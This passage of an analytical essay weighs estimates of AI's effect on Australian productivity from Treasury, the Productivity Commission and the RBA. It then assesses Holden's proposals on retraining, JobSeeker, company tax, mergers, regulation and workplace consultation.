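Switzer gives the corresponding rise in GDP per person, from $99,200 to $157,300. That is a little under 1.2% a year, so almost all of the projected improvement in living standards depends on the productivity assumption. He says that with productivity growth of 0.8%, government debt would rise towards 30% of GDP, from about 26% now.

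The 1.2% assumption predates Treasury's optimism about AI. Greg Jericho, writing in The Point's *The Intergenerational Report has found its shiny new toy*, explains that it is based on a 30-year average, and that the first Intergenerational Report, in 2002, projected 1.5%. Treasury also assumed 1.2% in its 2023 report, when it expected much less from AI. *Tech alone won't boost Australia's productivity*, from the Australian Computer Society's news service, said the 2023 report predicted that AI and robotics would "barely move the productivity needle". Treasury has therefore become far more enthusiastic about AI in three years without raising its central number. AI has made the old assumption easier to defend after a decade in which growth fell well short of it.

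### The objection that little would change

Bill Browne, a programme director at the Australia Institute, a think tank, argues that the government's figures do not match its language. In The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), he writes that the gains the Commission and Treasury promise from AI are enough "to roughly maintain the status quo". Productivity grew by 1.2% a year a decade ago, before ChatGPT existed, and even $116 billion is small beside a $2.7 trillion economy. He argues that the AI companies and the government's modellers "can't both be right", because if the companies succeed in building machines as capable as human experts, growth should be many times faster and workers would have reason to fear for their jobs.

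Browne is right that 1.2% would be ordinary by historical standards, but he underrates the change it would require. He writes of productivity growth *continuing* at 1.2%, when growth would have to at least triple from its recent rate to return to that level. He also treats $116 billion as the top of the Commission's range, whereas the Commission considers it a likely minimum and cites studies with gains several times larger.

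Holden's objection is stronger against Treasury's range of outcomes. In the article Treasury published on 1 September, Chalmers wrote that AI was shaping up to be "the biggest economic transformation in our lifetime". Yet the best case in the Treasury paper, productivity growth of 2% a year, is no better than Australia achieved around the turn of the century with computers and market reform. Treasury has no scenario resembling Anthropic's two faster ones, in which GDP grows by more than 5% a year. Treasury could reasonably consider those unlikely, but a 40-year projection whose first chapter is about AI ought to include at least one such case, at least to test the effects on jobs and tax revenue.

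The federal opposition made the opposite complaint. The Queenslander's *‘Keep up or languish’* (2026) reports that, the day before the release, the Opposition Leader, Angus Taylor, accused the government of relying on rosy productivity assumptions to improve its budget forecasts. The recent record supports Taylor's criticism, while Browne's depends on how capable AI becomes and how widely firms use it. Both could prove justified at different times if growth stays weak for some years and then rises well past 1.2%.

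### Where Holden's argument fits

Acemoglu and the Commission measure something close to the modest gains that Holden and his co-authors expect from AI tools alone. They take the tasks that people do now and estimate how much more cheaply AI could do them. Apart from the investment in the Commission's last step, they leave out how the economy adjusts. Someone who accepts Holden's argument can therefore accept the 4.3% estimate and still think that AI's eventual effect will be much larger.

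Lennox and Dixon allow for more change. Workers in their model move between occupations, and the mix of tasks within occupations shifts by the equivalent of about two-thirds of current work. But the model leaves out new kinds of task, and its firms choose a method for each task separately. It has no obvious way to represent a redesign that makes a whole series of tasks unnecessary, as the electric factory did when it removed the central shaft.

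Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 8% to 13% over ten years is the closest to Holden's reasoning. They compared AI with past technological revolutions, and such a comparison includes whatever factories gained by reorganising around electricity. The estimate's weak point is its timing, because electricity took decades to have that effect.

Most of the estimates do not include faster innovation, which Danielle Wood considers one of AI's main attractions. The Commission says it could push the long-term gain well above 2.3% but does not estimate by how much. Lennox and Dixon exclude it. Treasury includes it in its better case, as one of the conditions for growth of 1.5% to 2%.

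Holden's emphasis on redesign is also a reason to doubt the ten-year figures. The Commission assumes that AI will be in profitable use across 14% of economic activity within the decade. If many of those uses become profitable only after firms reorganise, some of the 4.3% gain will arrive later than the Commission expects, even if the eventual total is higher.

The 9.8% management gap with the United States that Holden and his co-authors cite suggests how much management might matter. The gap is in multifactor productivity, so the comparable figure for AI is the Commission's minimum estimate of 2.3%, not its 4.3%. Closing the whole gap would raise multifactor productivity by about four times that minimum. No country closes such a gap quickly, and the two gains would overlap because well-managed firms are also more likely to reorganise successfully around AI.

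## How firms adopt AI and what governments should do

By mid-2025 most large Australian firms used AI somewhere in their business, but few had reorganised around it. Holden's central claim is that the large gains come from reorganising, so there has been little opportunity to test it in Australia. The evidence so far mildly supports it. A government that accepts the claim should worry more about what stops firms changing how they work than about which tools they buy.

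### Any use and broad use

For *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), staff at the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the central bank, interviewed 105 firms between June and August 2025 about their spending on technology. The firms volunteered, and 90 had at least 200 employees, so the results lean towards big business. Manufacturers made up 22% of the sample but account for only 6% of Australian employment. Household services, including health and education, made up 12% of the sample but account for 36% of employment, so the survey is weakest on the services where productivity is hardest to raise.

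Two-thirds of the firms had adopted AI in some form. Nearly 40% described their use as minimal, which usually meant staff used an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT to summarise emails or do research. Around 30% had gone further. Most of these used AI to help with tasks such as forecasting demand or managing stock, and a smaller group relied on it across several lines of business for critical work such as detecting fraud. Employees had often started using AI before their employer had a plan for it.

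Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, gave a much lower figure in Startup Daily's *Only 7% of Australian businesses broadly use AI. That should worry us* (2026). The headline refers to all businesses, but the 7% is the share of small and medium enterprises that say they make broad use of AI. Leigh cites no source and does not define "broad use", so the figure is only a rough guide.

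The two figures are compatible because they cover different firms and different depths of use. A 500-person company where one team uses a chatbot to tidy its emails counts as an adopter, and so does a bank that checks every transaction with AI. The number of adopters can therefore rise quickly while work stays much the same. EY's *The economic upside of AI for Australia* cites National AI Centre data showing a marked rise in adoption over the two years to December 2024, but that rise is weak evidence of how many firms had reorganised their work.

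### Whether reorganising pays

Few firms in the RBA survey reported material productivity gains from AI, and returns on their investment were mixed. Holden would expect this of firms that had mostly added AI to existing work, but so would a sceptic who thinks AI is less useful than its sellers claim.

A second finding supports Holden more. Most firms that had raised their labour productivity in recent years said they had invested considerably in technology and improved their internal processes. But that investment included robotics and other automation, and the RBA did not compare firms that reorganised with similar firms that only bought the technology. Good management could also explain the gains, since well-run firms may do both.

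National investment figures are also a poor test. Spending on information technology rose by almost 80% in a decade, and software's share of private business investment rose from about 6% to 10.5%, while productivity growth stayed weak. But much of the money went on defending against cyber attacks and replacing systems near the end of their lives, which firms did not generally expect to raise productivity. The weak growth is therefore poor evidence that firms bought technology and failed to reorganise.

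The RBA also cites research on American manufacturing by McElheran and colleagues, who found signs of a "J-curve" among older firms. Productivity fell after these firms adopted AI, because they had to adjust their organisation and production, and rose only later. If Australian firms follow the same path, those that reorganise the most could see the largest initial falls in productivity.

Zero-till farming, which Leigh describes, is an Australian example of a technology that paid off through changes in how people worked. Growers plant crops without first turning over the soil. This required different machinery and much local trial and error, and farmers learned it largely from one another. By the late 2000s, adoption in the winter cereal regions had reached 80–90%, which one account says took 40 years.

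### What firms expect for jobs

About half of the surveyed firms expected AI to reduce their headcount slightly over the next three years, if nothing else changed. They thought the largest effect might take three to five years, compared with one to three for most other technology. Firms had so far moved most displaced staff into other roles with minor retraining, and some expected business growth to offset the losses.

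The jobs they considered most at risk included bookkeeping, payroll, loan assessment, clerical support, contact-centre work and junior professional roles. They expected to need more data engineers, cybersecurity staff and people who could redesign business processes. Many already struggled to find workers with the technical skills to introduce AI.

By November 2026, AI's effect on employment was still hard to see. Sarah Hunter, the RBA's assistant governor for economics, said in a speech quoted in MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026) that most firms the bank talks to reported no effect on headcount and expected none over the next year. Job advertisements and employment had been somewhat weaker in occupations more exposed to AI, especially for younger workers. Hunter called the differences modest and said it was too early to know whether AI had caused them.

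Major (2026), an RBA economist, explains in *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* why the cause is hard to establish. Major ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could automate and compares how they fared before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The ranking measures what AI could do in a job, not whether employers use it. Jobs highly exposed to automation also tend to be those where AI can assist workers, which may raise demand for those workers. These occupations may also have changed for other reasons, such as the spread of working from home.

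### How soon the gains will arrive

Hunter gave the speech on 9 November 2026. Lee Robson, in *How to use the RBA's predictions to get ahead of the curve*, reports that she saw limited evidence of AI raising productivity across the economy, and compared AI with electricity, whose biggest gains took decades. (Robson is a co-founder of a firm called The Agitators, not the Productivity Commission's deputy chair.) Hunter had expressed a similar view a year earlier, saying in the RBA's *Transcript of Question & Answer Session Why Productivity Matters for Central Bankers* that gains were unlikely within three to six months and might come almost in waves.

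Luci Ellis, Westpac's chief economist and Hunter's predecessor at the RBA, is more optimistic about timing. She argued in December 2026 that the productivity benefits are coming, perhaps sooner than some people think, according to interest.co.nz's *Super-charging the already skilled*. The two views may not differ much, since gains that arrived in five years would be very early compared with those from electricity but still too late to affect the RBA's near-term forecasts.

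Whether AI raises demand or supply matters for interest rates. ActionForex's *RBA's Hunter Warns AI Boom Could Lift Inflation and Interest Rates* (2026) reports Hunter's concern that the investment boom could push up prices before it makes the economy more productive. Data centres need builders, electricians and equipment now, but any extra output comes later. An earlier Westpac column on ActionForex describes the opposite risk. If the RBA assumes weak productivity growth when AI has in fact raised supply, it will mistake faster GDP growth for excess demand and keep policy too tight.

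Other bank economists fall between the two. Sally Auld, in NAB's *Australian economy getting real about AI*, expects a gradual shift with uneven benefits. Commonwealth Bank chief economist Yeaman (2026), in *AI can lift Australia's growth*, thinks AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, more than twice what the Productivity Commission's estimate implies. Yeaman expects most of the benefit to come from adoption, even though about $150 billion of data centres are in the pipeline in Australia.

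American figures have not settled whether generative AI lifts productivity growth. Lee Robson cites Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued in February 2026 that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025 and that the economy had entered a "harvest phase". Carl Benedikt Frey's adjusted figure for the same year is much lower.

Holden's argument supports Hunter on timing, because it implies that the gains will be delayed while firms reorganise. But it also implies that faster reorganisation would bring the gains forward, so Ellis could be right. Lee Robson thinks small firms could lead, because a business with 15 staff can redraw a workflow on a whiteboard in an afternoon. Leigh is less sure that small firms have the time. He describes an owner who does the payroll, chases invoices and serves customers, with nobody to spare for experiments. The evidence on adoption supports Leigh, because larger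 firms use AI more.

### Help for workers

Only two recommendations in the May 2026 paper are specifically about AI. One is that government should avoid heavy regulation. The other is a national Technology Adaptation Fund to help workers displaced by AI retrain and move into new jobs. Holden and his co-authors would open the fund to both workers and industry, but they don't specify its size, funding source or eligibility rules.

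Reorganisation produces gains but leaves some people worse off, and the fund is meant to help them. It might also make reorganisation easier, since staff who can count on help have less reason to resist. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult. If RBA economists can't yet tell whether AI or something else has weakened an occupation, a fund administrator will struggle to tell why one payroll clerk lost a job. The fund could also miss the people affected first. Major notes that overseas studies find young people having more trouble getting work in exposed occupations, rather than more layoffs, and a graduate who was never hired can't claim for a lost job.

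In the same paper, Holden and his co-authors propose raising JobSeeker, the unemployment benefit, from $781 a fortnight to $1,200 for the first three months and $1,000 after that. This would help workers displaced by AI without anyone having to prove that AI caused the job loss. For a single worker on two-thirds of the average wage, the current payment replaces 27% of previous earnings in the first two months, the lowest share in the OECD. They argue that people with so little money search for work less effectively, for instance because they cannot afford to travel to interviews.

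The workforce development levy is also a general measure. Medium and large businesses would pay it, then claim back what they spent on eligible training. At an illustrative rate of 1%, a firm with a $50 million payroll would owe $500,000. If it already spent that much on eligible training, it would get the full amount back. If it spent only $200,000, the government would keep the other $300,000 and could use it to fund courses that the market fails to provide.

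Firms underinvest in training partly because a competitor may hire the workers they have paid to train. The levy addresses this problem, but firms may relabel what they already do as training. Holden and his co-authors suspect that some businesses use the Research and Development Tax Incentive in a similar way, to reduce their tax instead of doing more research. The levy would need tight rules on what counts as training, and these would be hard to write because AI skills change quickly and much of the learning happens on the job, outside any accredited course.

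For individuals, the paper proposes a wider tax deduction. At present people can't deduct the cost of education unrelated to their current job, so a bookkeeper can deduct a course in bookkeeping but not one in data engineering. Holden and his co-authors would allow a deduction for the data engineering course if that field were short of workers. On a $10,000 course, someone who pays 30 cents of tax on each extra dollar would save $3,000. People could claim the deduction whether or not they had a job, but an unemployed person with little taxable income would gain little unless they could carry the deduction forward or receive cash instead. The deduction is better suited to people who can see the change coming and retrain while still in work.

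### Company tax and the cost of reorganising

The company tax cut is another proposal that Holden would want even without AI. He and his co-authors would lower the rate from 30% to 20% over a decade through "bonus depreciation" on new investment. An immediate cut would cost the government revenue on profits from machines and buildings that firms have already bought. Bonus depreciation limits the benefit to new purchases.

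The measure usually lets a firm deduct more of the cost in the first year. If equipment costs $100,000 and lasts five years, a firm using even depreciation deducts $20,000 a year, which saves $6,000 in tax at a 30% rate. If it could deduct half the cost at once and spread the rest evenly over the five years, it would deduct $60,000 in the first year and save $18,000. The total saving over five years is still $30,000, but getting more of it early makes the purchase more attractive. Holden and his co-authors would let the government raise the bonus over the decade to control the loss of revenue. They do not explain how the bonus would work alongside a falling headline tax rate, which makes every deduction worth less.

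The measure suits data centres and robots better than the reorganisation Holden emphasises. Much of the cost of reorganising is subscriptions, training and staff time, which firms can generally deduct in the year they spend the money, so the tax rate has little effect on whether a project is worthwhile. If a profitable firm spends $100,000 on a new workflow that brings in $110,000, a 30% tax leaves it with an after-tax cost of $70,000 and a return of $77,000. At 20%, the figures are $80,000 and $88,000, so the gain is 10% either way. A lower rate might still persuade a multinational to put a very profitable operation in Australia, but it isn't a targeted way to get a local hospital or insurer to reorganise.

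The paper's proposal on mergers could matter more here. The paper cites research showing that when a well-managed firm buys a badly managed plant, the plant's management, productivity and sales improve. It proposes that the competition regulator's merger guidelines recognise this benefit while still protecting competition. If reorganisation depends on good managers, takeovers are one way to spread them. But spreading good management through takeovers can conflict with protecting competition. Few firms in the RBA survey named competitive pressure as a dominant motive for investing in technology, and a merger that reduced competition would weaken that motive further.

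The government has adopted similar but smaller measures. Leigh points to the May 2026 budget, which made permanent a rule letting small businesses immediately deduct assets worth up to $20,000. The government is also scrapping non-compete clauses for people who earn less than $183,000, so they can take what they know to another employer.

### Regulation and uncertainty

Holden warns against "knee-jerk regulation". The joint paper is blunter and says the government should not take a "European approach" to "strangling technological adoption". Neither identifies a rule that Australia should avoid or keep.

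The Productivity Commission wants governments to check first whether existing law, such as consumer protection and privacy law, already covers the harms AI might cause, then fix any gaps, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. In its August 2025 interim report, it also asked the government to pause work on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI until that check was complete. Holden's view is similar, but the Commission also sets out how to determine when a new rule is necessary.

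The government at first took the same approach. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it relied mainly on existing laws and did not go ahead with the guardrails. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for legal requirements on AI use and data centres, according to Michael West Media's *Report reveals extent of AI boost to Australian economy*. Energy Minister Chris Bowen has since said that data centres will have to underwrite new renewable generation to offset the power they use. That requirement raises the cost of building AI infrastructure in Australia but hardly affects whether an accounting firm reorganises its work. The legal requirements on AI use could matter much more to Holden's argument, depending on their details.

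Researchers at the e61 Institute and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) make a different argument, that unclear rules themselves delay investment. In an invented example, a lender can spend $1 million on an AI system that will save it $1.8 million, but there is an even chance that a new law will force it to spend another $600,000 rebuilding the system. It would make $800,000 without the law or $200,000 with it, an average of $500,000. If it waits a year to find out whether the law will pass, it loses $100,000 in savings but can build the system correctly the first time and make $700,000. So it waits, even though investing now would be profitable either way.

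The RBA survey partly supports both sides. Firms named the volume and complexity of regulation as a major drag on their productivity, which supports Holden's argument, although they were talking about environmental, energy, tax, privacy and workplace rules, not mainly about AI. They also said that policy uncertainty slows investment and hiring, and listed unclear regulation among the reasons they could not predict AI's effects. Andrew Hauser, the RBA's deputy governor, blames Australia's weak productivity on both regulatory burdens and too little business investment in technology, capital and innovation, according to International Business Times' *Government Red Tape or Big Business Inaction* (2026).

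The e61 and UTS argument conflicts with Holden's only if avoiding hasty rules means leaving the law unsettled until everyone knows what AI can do. That could take many years, and firms would be unsure of the rules in the meantime. The argument is compatible with light rules that the government states clearly and early. A regulator that explains how current law applies to an AI loan assessment adds no new burden and removes a reason for firms to delay adopting AI. Holden's position would be stronger if he asked for such guidance as well as restraint.

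### Who decides in the workplace

Danielle Wood's view that workplace agreements should not block new technology is directly relevant to firms that reorganise around AI. Using a chatbot to draft emails rarely involves an enterprise agreement, but a hospital that rebuilds its wards around better predictions may need to change rosters, duties and staffing levels, which agreements often cover. The more a firm reorganises, as Holden advises, the more likely it is to need its workers' consent.

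Before the government's economic reform roundtable in August 2025, the Australian Council of Trade Unions called for agreements that would require employers to consult staff before introducing AI and to give guarantees on job security and retraining. It argues that workers will cooperate with a change if they share the benefits and have some protection from the losses.

Unions also have a productivity argument on their side. Leigh writes that the people closest to a task often know where the delays are, and that good adoption means "redesigning work with the people who understand it". A duty to consult would take time but might produce better workflows. But a guarantee that no job will change could rule out the reorganisation that produces the gain. Wood's objection is much stronger against such a guarantee than against consultation or paid retraining, which Holden also wants employers to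 provide more of.
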